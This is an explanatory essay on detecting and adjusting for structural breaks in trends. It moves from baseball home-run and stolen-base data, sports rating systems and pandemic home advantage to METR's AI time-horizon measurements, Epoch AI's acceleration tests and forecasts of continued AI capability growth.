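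The difference-in-differences method from the shift ban also works here, using ratios instead of subtraction because the groups started at different levels. If Triple-A home runs had fallen by the same percentage as those in the Class A leagues, there would have been about 3,410. The actual number was 69% higher. That estimate combines the usual difference between the minor-league and major-league balls with whatever was special about the 2019 major-league ball, since Triple-A got both at once.

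Triple-A might also have had stronger hitters in 2019. FanGraphs' *Musings on Minor League Home Runs* checked this by following only hitters who played for the same Triple-A team in both years. The share of their fly balls that became home runs rose from 10.2% to 17.3%. For returning hitters in the two previous pairs of seasons, that share had risen about one point and then fallen about one, so a seven-point rise was far outside the usual range.

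A comparison group is useful only while nothing else affects it. In 2021 home runs per game rose 47% at Double-A, from 0.75 to 1.10, although the type of ball had not changed. Triple-A's rate fell 9%, from 1.37 to 1.24. Someone using Double-A as the comparison would wrongly conclude that something had cut Triple-A's home runs by 38%. The ball alone had explained the 2019 rates well, but it could not explain those of 2021. Baseball America's *Why Did Home Runs Surge Throughout The Minors In 2021?* (2021) suggests several causes for the rise, including a season that skipped the cold of April and hitters who accepted more strikeouts in exchange for power.

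### A change-point test, its false alarms and its delay

A change-point test is a rule for deciding when a series of numbers has moved too far for chance to be a good explanation. One common version, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, adds up small surpluses over the expected value and signals a change when the total passes a set threshold. It suits a forecaster following a season as it happens.

Suppose MLB teams play 90 games a week. At the 2018 rate of about 1.15 home runs per team per game, a forecaster expects 207 home runs a week, and chance alone moves the weekly total by about 14 (one standard deviation). Each week the forecaster does the following:

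1. Subtract 207 from the week's total and divide by 14.4, which gives the surplus in standard deviations.
2. Subtract 0.5, so that ordinary small surpluses don't accumulate.
3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero whenever it would go negative.
4. Raise an alarm when the running total passes a threshold, such as 4.

A second running total, with the signs reversed, detects falls. At the 2019 rate of 1.39, a typical week has 250 home runs, a surplus of 3 standard deviations. The running total for rises would reach 2.5 after one week and 5.0 after two, which would set off the alarm.

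A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but real changes slower to detect. The table uses standard values for this test.

| Threshold | Time between false alarms | Delay for a 21% rise | Delay for a 7% rise | Delay for a 3.5% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 168 weeks | 2.2 weeks | 8.4 weeks | 27 weeks |
| 5 | 465 weeks | 2.6 weeks | 10.4 weeks | 38 weeks |

With about 26 weeks in a season, a threshold of 4 gives a false alarm every six or seven seasons, and a threshold of 5 gives one every eighteen. Both detect a change as large as 2019's within three weeks, but they usually take a whole season to detect a 3.5% rise. A forecaster who follows twenty statistics at a threshold of 4 should expect about three false alarms a year.

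The table also assumes that the forecaster should expect 207 home runs every week. Home runs are scarcer in cold weather. Baseball America's *New Ball Is Sparking An Offensive Explosion In Triple-A* reports that the four full-season minor-league levels finished April 2018 with home-run rates at 90% to 97% of where they ended the season. A 5% shortfall is about 0.7 standard deviations in a single week, but over a cold month it would look like the beginning of a break, so the forecaster needs a separate expected number for each part of the season.

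Searching past seasons for a break, as Whalen and colleagues did, carries a similar risk of false alarms. When the date is known in advance, a before-and-after difference of two standard errors is conventionally enough evidence of a change. A search through every possible date will often find a difference that large by luck, so the usual requirement rises to about three. This is one reason a known date is useful. Everyone knew when Triple-A's ball had changed, and by April the difference was already clear, with a home run every 32 plate appearances at Triple-A and every 53 at Double-A.

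An alarm shows that the numbers moved, but not why they moved or whether they will move back. The test would have caught the 2015 jump within weeks and raised another alarm in 2018, when the ball partly reverted, but only the drag measurements showed that the two changes were connected.

### Scaling the old seasons

Before the 2024 season, Todd Zola knew when the stolen-base rules had changed and expected their effect to last. League-wide steals had risen 41% in 2023, the first season under the new rules. But his projections average three seasons, and two of those came before the change.

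Take an invented player who stole 18, 20 and 27 bases in 2021, 2022 and 2023. With Marcel's 5/4/3 weights, the average is

(5×27 + 4×20 + 3×18) / 12 = 22.4

The unadjusted average forecasts a sharp fall for a runner who has barely changed relative to the league, since 27 steals in 2023 are worth about 19 in 2022 (27 / 1.41). Multiplying the two older seasons by 1.41 turns 20 into 28.2 and 18 into 25.4, which raises the average to 27.0.

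Zola's alternative, in RotoWire, is to convert the 2023 figures to the old conditions, take the average, and convert the result to the new conditions. If every player gets the same conversion factor, the answer is again 27.0. The 2019 home runs were simpler to adjust. Zola expected that season to be the exception, so he only had to scale them down before using them in projections for 2020 to 2022.

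Using 1.41 for both older seasons treats stealing as equally common in 2021 and 2022. If the league stole a tenth fewer bases in 2021 than in 2022, that season's factor should be 1.57, which raises the projection to 27.7.

The forecaster could also discard the old seasons, which avoids estimating a factor but leaves only one season of evidence. To compare the options, suppose the player's true level is 27 steals a year under the new rules and 19.1 under the old, and that his yearly totals vary around those levels as random counts do.

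| Method | Average forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 5/4/3 weights, no correction | 22.4 | 5.4 |
| 2023 only | 27.0 | 5.2 |
| 5/4/3 weights, older seasons × 1.41 | 27.0 | 3.4 |

Discarding the old data is hardly better than using it uncorrected, because one season of steals is so noisy. Scaling the old data cuts the error by more than a third, but the table overstates this gain because its figures are calculated as if 1.41 were exactly right for this player.

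Zola doubted that one factor would fit every player. He separated how often players tried to steal from how often they succeeded, and compared 2022 with 2023 in groups of ten players. The ten with the lowest success rates in 2022 improved from 58.4% to 72.9%, while the ten with the highest rates fell from 98.4% to 81.4%. He concluded that poor base-stealers had gained most from the rules.

Much of that pattern would have appeared without any rule change, because extreme success rates in one season usually move back towards the average in the next. The rules are unlikely to have made the best base-stealers 17 points worse, so some of the 14.5-point gain at the bottom must also be luck evening out. Zola suspected that a single season of data was very noisy and applied only part of the correction, which was a good decision even if the bigger gains for weak runners were partly due to luck.

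Zola also overrode the formula by hand for Bo Bichette, who had stolen 25, 13 and 5 bases from 2021 to 2023. The adjustment would have projected 16 for 2024. Zola left Bichette's older seasons unscaled and projected 8, because he expected Bichette to run a little more than in 2023 but far less than he used to.

The Triple-A home-run data allow a cleaner test of scaling, because the FanGraphs analyst pulled each hitter's 2018 rate towards the mean before sorting hitters into groups. The first two columns of figures below show the percentage of fly balls that became home runs. The other columns show the 2019 predictions from multiplying the 2018 rate by the average ratio (1.70) or adding the average gain (7.1 points).

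| Hitters, by 2018 power | 2018 | 2019 | 2018 × 1.70 | 2018 + 7.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 5.3 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 12.4 |
| Second | 8.4 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 15.5 |
| Third | 11.3 | 17.9 | 19.2 | 18.4 |
| Highest quarter | 15.8 | 25.1 | 26.8 | 22.9 |

Adding the same number of points to every hitter is more accurate than multiplying for three of the four groups. Multiplying underestimates the gains of weak hitters, who gained almost as many points as everyone else. Before applying a factor like 1.41 to players at the extremes, it is worth checking for each statistic whether the break's effect is closer to multiplying or adding.

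A player's raw statistics can improve while he gets worse relative to his league. Baseball America's *New Ball Has Made 2019 A Season Unlike Any Other* (2019) describes a hypothetical hitter promoted from Double-A to Triple-A halfway through 2019. His OPS (on-base percentage plus slugging) rises from .740 to .800, but the average was .690 at Double-A and .815 at Triple-A, so he has gone from comfortably above average to slightly below it.

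Zola's corrections were only temporary. A three-year average for 2026 uses 2023 to 2025, all played under the new rules.

### Ratings that update after every game

Forecasters who predict match results often use Elo ratings, which they update after each game. Moreland and Superdock (2018), in *Predicting outcomes for games of skill*, give the formula as

new rating = old rating + κ × (result − expected result)

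The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and usually 0.5 for a tie. The expected result is the win probability implied by the difference between the two teams' ratings. In their version, a team rated 300 points below its opponent wins about 16% of the time. The number κ sets the size of the update step. Forecasters usually choose it by trying different values on past games.

Suppose a team signs several excellent players and is now 100 points better than its rating. It will win 63% of its games against opponents with the same rating, while the formula predicts 50%. With κ = 20, its rating rises by an average of 2.6 points per game at first, and by less as the gap shrinks. Closing half the gap takes about 26 games, which is longer than a 17-game NFL season, compared with about 8 games with κ = 60.

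The larger step makes forecasts worse in seasons when nothing changes, because a win over an equal opponent adds 30 points even if it was luck. If a team's true strength stays fixed, its rating will still vary around the right value, with a standard deviation of about 44 points at κ = 20 and 77 points at κ = 60. Against an equal opponent, errors of that size shift the win probability by about 6 and 10 percentage points. A step chosen to forecast well in seasons without a change will therefore be too small after a break.

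Elo forecasts wins using only the differences between teams' ratings, so a break that helps all teams equally, such as a livelier ball, doesn't affect its forecasts.

Moreland and Superdock made one adjustment for known transitions, pulling each rating part of the way back towards its starting value every off-season. Glicko instead estimates how uncertain each rating is, a quantity called the rating deviation. When the deviation is large, each result moves the rating further. The forecaster can therefore raise the deviation when teams are likely to have changed and let new results bring it down again.

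*A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (Shelopugin and Sirotkin, 2026) increases the uncertainty in each club's rating, called the deviation φ, at the start of a season. Every quarter of a year φ grows to √(φ² + 14²), and at the start of a season it grows by a further 16 points for first-division clubs and 34 for second-division clubs, whose squads change more. A deviation of 60 rises to about 62 after an ordinary quarter, but at a new season it rises to about 78 in the first division and 96 in the second. Early results then move the club's rating roughly 1.6 times as far as they otherwise would in the first division, and 2.4 times as far in the second.

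The seasonal increase makes forecasts of club matches slightly more accurate. On about 311,000 club matches from seasons starting in 2021 or later, removing it raised the log loss, a penalty for giving low probabilities to what happened, by 0.0013 from a base of 0.584. Removing home advantage raised it by 0.0097. For international matches, the forecasts were slightly better without the increase. In *An Adaptive Glicko-2 Rating Framework for Probabilistic Football Forecasting and Season Simulation*, Nguyen and Tran (2026) adjusted Premier League ratings at season starts and transfer windows, and this alone improved their accuracy score by 0.33%. Most clubs probably change little over a summer, so an average over all matches doesn't show how much the adjustment helps with the few that change a lot.

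### Empty stadiums

Home advantage in football fell temporarily in 2020, when the pandemic kept spectators out of most matches. Shelopugin and Sirotkin measure it as the difference between the points that home and away teams win per match. It was 0.49 in 2018 and 0.36 in the 2020 season. In the top divisions of England, Spain, Germany, Italy and France, which played almost the whole season in empty stadiums, it was 0.15.

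A forecaster in 2021 who treated the latest season as the best guide would have underestimated home teams once crowds returned. Dropping that season would have avoided the error but discarded useful data. Visiting teams still travelled to matches without crowds, so those matches help separate the effect of the crowd from the effect of travel. Shelopugin and Sirotkin label every match that had no spectators or a limited number, and estimate separate terms for the crowd and for travel. On average across leagues, the crowd accounts for nearly half of the baseline home advantage (0.101, against 0.119 for travel). The model sets the crowd term to zero for an empty stadium and restores it when spectators return.

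Home advantage didn't fully recover. It was 0.39 in 2025, down from 0.49 in 2018. Most of that drop fits a trend that began before the pandemic, so it needn't be a lasting effect of the pandemic. Home advantage had already been falling by about 0.01 a year, from about 0.65 in the early 2000s, and seven more years at that pace would have taken it from 0.49 to 0.42.

Slow drift of this kind calls for gradually discounting old data. When Shelopugin and Sirotkin estimate the model, they reduce a match's weight by 5% every quarter, so a match from two years ago counts 66% as much as a new one. Marcel is a very different method, but its 5/4/3 weights give a similar discount, with the oldest season counting 60% as much as the newest.

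### What keeps its order

The four groups of Triple-A hitters in the table ranked in the same order for power in 2019 as in 2018, although all their rates had changed. In *New rules, old habits*, Ricou (2026) used records from 101 leagues in seven sports to examine whether whole leagues also keep their order through a rule change.

The clearest case is football, where dozens of leagues raised the limit on substitutions from three per team to five, starting in the summer of 2020. Under the old limit, teams in 14 top European leagues made about 2.85 substitutions a match. The leagues differed mainly in how often teams used all three, from 76% of the time in Scotland to 95% in Portugal. Under the new limit, the leagues differed more but kept nearly the same order. The rank correlation between the old and new orders was 0.89, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Between consecutive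 ordinary seasons under the old limit, it was 0.80 to 0.87.

Ricou calculated the 0.89 after seeing the new seasons, so it describes what happened. Ricou also wrote down a prediction for 12 second divisions before collecting their data. That prediction is a better test, and it held with a correlation of 0.73. By 2025–26, the old order's correlation with the current order had fallen to 0.60, which fits the slow drift that also occurs when no rule changes.

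The order was more useful than the old averages. Most teams were already at the limit of three, so nobody could tell from the counts how many substitutions coaches would have liked to make. Most leagues made about 76% of their rise to 2025–26 in the first season under the limit of five, so that season's average was a good guide to the new level, but too low.

The evidence from other sports is mixed, with leagues keeping their order in four of the eight tests Ricou fixed in advance. When basketball outside North America moved its three-point line further from the basket in 2010, the share of shots taken from three fell by about a tenth in each league, and the leagues kept their order. After the shot clock changed in 2014, they also kept their order in two measures of how coaches shared out playing time, but they kept it too weakly in pace of play to pass the test. Volleyball leagues kept their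 order in the number of players used but not in substitutions per set.

The other two failures were in ice hockey and baseball, where Ricou had four leagues each and only a perfect match could pass. Ricou calculated that only about four of the eight tests would have succeeded even if the true correlation had been 0.7 in every case. The four successes are therefore what one would expect if the order usually holds fairly well, but tests this small can't rule out that it fails in some sports.

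Rankings of leagues also last better than rankings of clubs. Under football's new substitution limit, a league kept about 91% of its distance from the average of all leagues from one season to the next, while a club kept about 52% of its distance from its own league's average. A forecast of a club's substitutions should therefore start from the league's latest figure and carry over about half of the club's previous distance from the league average. Part of that distance will probably disappear if the manager leaves, because managers who changed clubs took some of it with them. The correlation between their old and new teams was 0.26 after allowing for what the new club had done before.

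## Testing whether the trend in AI capabilities has broken

One trend in AI capabilities has also changed pace. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates their time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Estimates of the doubling time since 2024 are mostly between three and four months. Extending these two trends from the same starting point gives forecasts that differ by a factor of about three after a year.

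To choose between them, a forecaster has to decide whether 2024 was a structural break and check that the AI systems changed, not just the test. Scientists studying baseball solved a similar problem by measuring the ball itself.

### How METR computes a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR measures how long each task takes people by paying professionals to finish it as fast as they can. These professionals have about five years' experience, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead. An AI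 system then attempts each task several times without help, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the 50% horizon as a way to express AI capabilities in human terms. For each AI system, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

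p = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here p is the probability of success, t is the task's length, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Solving for p = 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β).

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These figures imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 has an 86% chance of success on a task that takes a person 15 minutes and a 26% chance on one that takes eight hours.

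A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI system works, which is usually much less. The system's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR's two-hour tasks are ones that would take a new employee, not an experienced one, two hours.

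### From seven months to less than four

Kwa and colleagues found that AI time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR already suspected then that growth had sped up in 2024, but it had data on only six systems, according to the post *metr time horizons now 10x year*. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated doubling times of about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 so far in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*.

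In January 2026 METR revised its suite of tasks, adding longer ones and removing some flawed ones. On the new suite, the doubling time was four months for systems released in 2024 and 2025 and three months for those released in 2025 alone. The table applies each estimate to a system with a five-hour horizon, about the longest that METR had measured at the start of 2026.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Horizon after 12 months |
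|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 2024, original suite | 185 days | 3.9 times | 20 hours |
| 2025 to August, original suite | 135 days | 6.5 times | 33 hours |
| 2024–25, revised suite | 4 months | 8 times | 40 hours |
| 2025, revised suite | 3 months | 16 times | 80 hours |

The post averages the last two estimates of the doubling time to about 3.5 months and rounds the growth to tenfold a year, so five hours becomes 50 after a year. The 2025 estimates are well below seven months on both task suites, so the new tasks can't be the only reason the trend is faster.

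The difference between a seven-month and a 3.5-month doubling time is hard to see at first. After t months, the faster trend is ahead by a factor of 2^(t/7), which is 1.35 after three months and 2 after seven. METR's uncertainty about a single system is often a factor of two in each direction. Measuring several systems in the meantime would make the difference detectable sooner, but a forecaster in mid-2024 had little chance of noticing the change from time horizons alone.

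METR published its next large revision on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suites. It also found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

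### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A change in one measure could be a quirk of that measure. In April 2026 the research group Epoch AI therefore looked for an acceleration in four of them, in a report titled *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026):

- the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI) into one score
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, on the revised suite
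- a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from several sets of competition and research problems
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a programming test that allows an AI system five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

For the last two, Epoch AI used the pattern of results to estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty. This works somewhat like an Elo rating, with the question as the opponent.

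Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. For the logarithm of the time horizon, a straight line means a constant doubling time, and a curve that bends upwards means the doubling time is shrinking.

| Curve | What it assumes about progress |
|---|---|
| One straight line | The pace never changes |
| Two straight lines | Reasoning models have their own level and pace |
| Line with at most one bend | The pace may change once, on whatever date fits best |
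| Log-augmented line | The pace rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | The pace rises steadily |
| Power law | Progress follows a power of time greater than 1 |
| Exponential | The pace grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | The measure reaches infinity on a finite date |

Reasoning models are AI systems trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview, in September 2024.

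A curve can fit the past closely and still forecast badly, as the constant-growth curve for three-point attempts did after 2019. Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by its errors on data from after the period it was fitted to. For METR's horizons, it first fitted the curves to systems released up to January 2024 and compared their forecasts with all later results. It then added the next system, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the series. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors in the six months after each fitting period.

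Epoch AI also repeated its analysis on four versions of the data, such as one with only the systems that set a new record and another with only the main numbered releases of three large developers. In one version it drew straight lines between records, because otherwise a company that releases models more often would seem to progress faster. Finally, it checked whether removing a single result, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve ranked first.

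On three of the four measures, the two separate lines gave the best forecasts and the evidence of acceleration was strong. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. That speedup would cut a seven-month doubling time to between 2.3 and 3.5 months, close to the estimates from METR's data.

WeirdML was the exception, because a single straight line with no acceleration forecast it best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained their systems for work with so few attempts and no tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a break.

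Several of the upward-bending curves did almost as well as the two lines on each of the three measures, so the test gives much stronger evidence that progress sped up than it does for either a single break or smooth acceleration. The difference matters for forecasting because the doubling time should now stay roughly constant if there was a single break to a faster rate in 2024, but should keep shrinking if progress is accelerating smoothly.

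Epoch AI also drew up its list of curves in 2026, when the importance of reasoning models was obvious. A forecaster in early 2024 could not have given these models a separate line, so the two lines' good record partly reflects hindsight. The term "reasoning models" also covers several changes, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computing power spent on each answer. Because these changes came within a few months of each other, the date of the shift is clearer than its cause, as with baseball's three base-running changes in 2023.

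### The forecast of a plateau

None of Epoch AI's eight curves levels off gradually. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted one that does. They used the horizons of 15 record-setting systems released up to November 2025 and the sigmoid curve

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where d is the release date and γ the ceiling that the horizon approaches. Growth in a sigmoid is fastest at its inflection point and slows after that. The best fit put this point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, so on this reading the slowdown had already begun.

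The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues say the comparison isn't fair. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, which depend almost entirely on the few most recent systems. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a 20% error counts the same for a five-minute horizon as for a two-hour one.

The sigmoid's forecast is easy to check, because the curve is exactly halfway to its ceiling at its inflection point. The horizons tdo lists are 1 hour 32 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. A curve that fits them closely must be near 1 hour 40 minutes at its inflection point in early June, so its ceiling is about 3 hours 20 minutes. METR had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper. Eleven days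 after that date, it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

METR had already explained why it doesn't fit sigmoid curves. Long before the inflection point, σ(x) is almost equal to eˣ, so the sigmoid is almost the exponential γe^(δ₂) × e^(δ₁d). Data from this phase determine the product γe^(δ₂) but not γ, the ceiling. Ceilings of four hours and four thousand hours can then fit almost equally well, and small errors in the last few measurements determine which one the fit produces.

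Ge and colleagues put more weight on a different model, which multiplies two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for the underlying model and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids grows exponentially at first, then at a falling rate as each technology matures, and finally levels off. Growth can look exponential for years because a new technology arrives as gains from the last one run out.

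The two-part model stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's horizon would have given about seven hours by then, so both curves should have been near that level. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 had already passed seven hours in February. So the paper compared a plateau with a continuation of the old trend, and the actual figures were above both.

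No plateau had appeared by November 2026, when METR's new results covered much longer tasks. METR also estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, partly because AI now helps with the research. The estimate uses Epoch AI's index instead of time horizons, and is summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Outsiders can't easily assess METR's confidence in it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

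Part of the argument still holds even though its predicted dates were wrong. If growth comes from a series of technologies that each run out, then a fast recent trend is good evidence about the current technology but weak evidence about whether another will follow. Ge and colleagues leave that question to experts in the field and say continued exponential growth is also plausible.

*metr time horizons now 10x year* makes a milder forecast on similar reasoning. It predicts that the doubling time will return to seven months during 2026 or 2027, because developers could expand reinforcement learning quickly only while it was a small part of their computing costs. This forecast still has a year to run. Even if it is right, the time horizon would not return to the old trend line. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months make the horizon about ten times as long as two years of doubling every seven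 months, and it would stay about ten times above the old trend afterwards.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest measured horizon at the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. She withdrew the forecast on 5 March, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains how she had reached it. When she made the forecast, the longest horizon was five hours, for Opus 4.5. Growth at the long-run pace would bring that to somewhat under 20 hours by December, and she raised the figure to 24 because recent growth might be faster.

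Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from 5. That is a doubling every two months, but a pace based on two noisy measurements is unreliable, and Cotra didn't rely on it. She was persuaded by Opus 4.6's results on the 19 tasks in the suite that would take people more than eight hours. It solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months of progress to come, she no longer found it plausible that AI systems would still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

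The forecast changed more because of the new starting point than because of a new view of the trend. Even at the old seven-month doubling time, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to 32 hours by December, already above her January median. To reach 100 hours by then, the horizon would have to double about every 3.3 months, near the fast end of the estimates since 2024.

However, the starting point was uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimate from only the tasks METR had never published was 7 hours 11 minutes. That would grow to 19 hours by December at the old pace, or to 52 hours if it doubled every 3.5 months. Cotra's January median would look reasonable at 19 hours and far too low at 52.

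Her January percentiles were too narrow for someone who thought the trend might have broken. The old pace gives 16 hours after a year and the 2025 pace on the revised suite gives 80, so her 80th percentile should probably have been well above 40. Like Davenport with the shift ban, she moved the old forecast a little in the right direction, but here the effect was far larger than the adjustment.

### When the test stops working

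Cotra called METR's benchmark nearly saturated. A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, and that the revised suite, barely a month old, was also close to saturation. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

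METR has to estimate the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50%, and for the best systems that length is in a range with hardly any tasks. The revised suite has about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, and none is longer than 30 hours. Running each task more often helps less than it would if attempts were independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that a system's attempts at the same task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected from independent attempts.

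In this range, choices in the analysis matter about as much as differences between systems. METR tested how much by re-estimating the horizon of Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Only unpublished tasks | Falls from 12 hours to about 7 |
| All attempts at tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | Falls from 12 hours to 9 |
| Other reasonable curves | Falls by up to 35% |
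| Correction for errors in task lengths | Falls by perhaps 30%, possibly by 0% or 60% |

The second row is odd because a better record produces a shorter horizon. Systems occasionally fail very easy tasks, and the logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently, which moves the point where it crosses 50% to the right. When METR removed the failures, the curve became steeper and crossed 50% earlier.

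The last row parallels Marcel's pull towards the mean. Expert estimates of a task's length are usually within a factor of four of the true value, and the tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones that experts overestimated. A system that solves half of the "20-hour" tasks may be solving tasks that actually take 12 or 15 hours.

In March 2026, METR also corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, an extra term that flattened the curves. The correction shortened its horizon estimates for recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on those for earlier systems. Someone who compared a February estimate with an April one could have seen a slowdown that came entirely from the correction.

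Errors in the human times affect the doubling time less than the horizons themselves. If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too, but the ratio between any two systems' horizons would stay the same, and so would the doubling time. ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data in November 2026 (*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*) and found that a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test for an error that grows with task length, which would change the doubling time. Such an error might arise if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals.

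A rough check supports the same conclusion. The horizon rose from 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling every 3.4 months. The doubling time is 4.5 months with the 7-hour figure from the unpublished tasks, and 5.6 months with 5.3 hours, the bottom of the confidence interval. The o3 figure has errors of its own and comes from the older suite, but the doubling time is under seven months in all three versions.

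### Human time and difficulty for AI

METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks of the revised suite. They estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the data, and their curves predicted the results on held-out tasks better than METR's curve did.

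The relation between task length and difficulty for AI is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A half-hour task in this suite is barely harder for AI than a three-minute one. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold rises.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, so the best systems crossed the flat stretch during 2023 and 2024. Some of the growth in those years needed little added ability, which makes it harder to date the change from the slow trend to the fast one. But o3 was well past 30 minutes in April 2025, so the flat stretch can't explain the fast growth after that.

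Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than the researchers' own improved horizons do. METR's trend may therefore be a good record of ability on software tasks even where it converts that ability into hours poorly. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relation between ability and human time may bend again on longer tasks, of which METR's newest suite has many. Another flat stretch in that relation would look like a sudden acceleration, and a steep one would look like a plateau.

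The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* takes this objection further. It argues that nobody can say whether AI is accelerating or stalling without a scale on which each unit always means the same improvement, as a degree of temperature does, and that no such scale exists for AI. This is a good reason to distrust a statement like "AI is improving exponentially" when it doesn't name a measure. The argument is weaker against Epoch AI's result, because the units of three differently constructed measures are unlikely to change in size at the same time by accident. But the measures aren't fully independent, since all three draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer and where reinforcement learning is easiest to use.

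AI progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons projected from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the projections implied. Some of this gap was predictable, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success, and METR had already found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result.

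METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The systems also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. A forecast of the next METR horizon can reasonably use the faster trend, but a forecast of how much research AI will do inside a company needs to start from the companies' own figures.

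## Comparing changes in AI with changes in a sport

Knowing why a trend changed helps a forecaster judge whether the change will last. The effect of the NBA's shorter three-point line ended when the league dropped it after three seasons, while left-handed hitters have kept what they gained from the ban on infield shifts. Government orders, scarce chips, new training methods and AI's own part in AI research have each changed the pace of AI progress since 2024 or could soon do so. Most of these are similar enough to changes in sport for a forecaster to borrow a method, but AI speeding up its own development is not.

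### Government orders, scarce chips and proposed bans

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the Anthropic withdrawal and argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system in practice.

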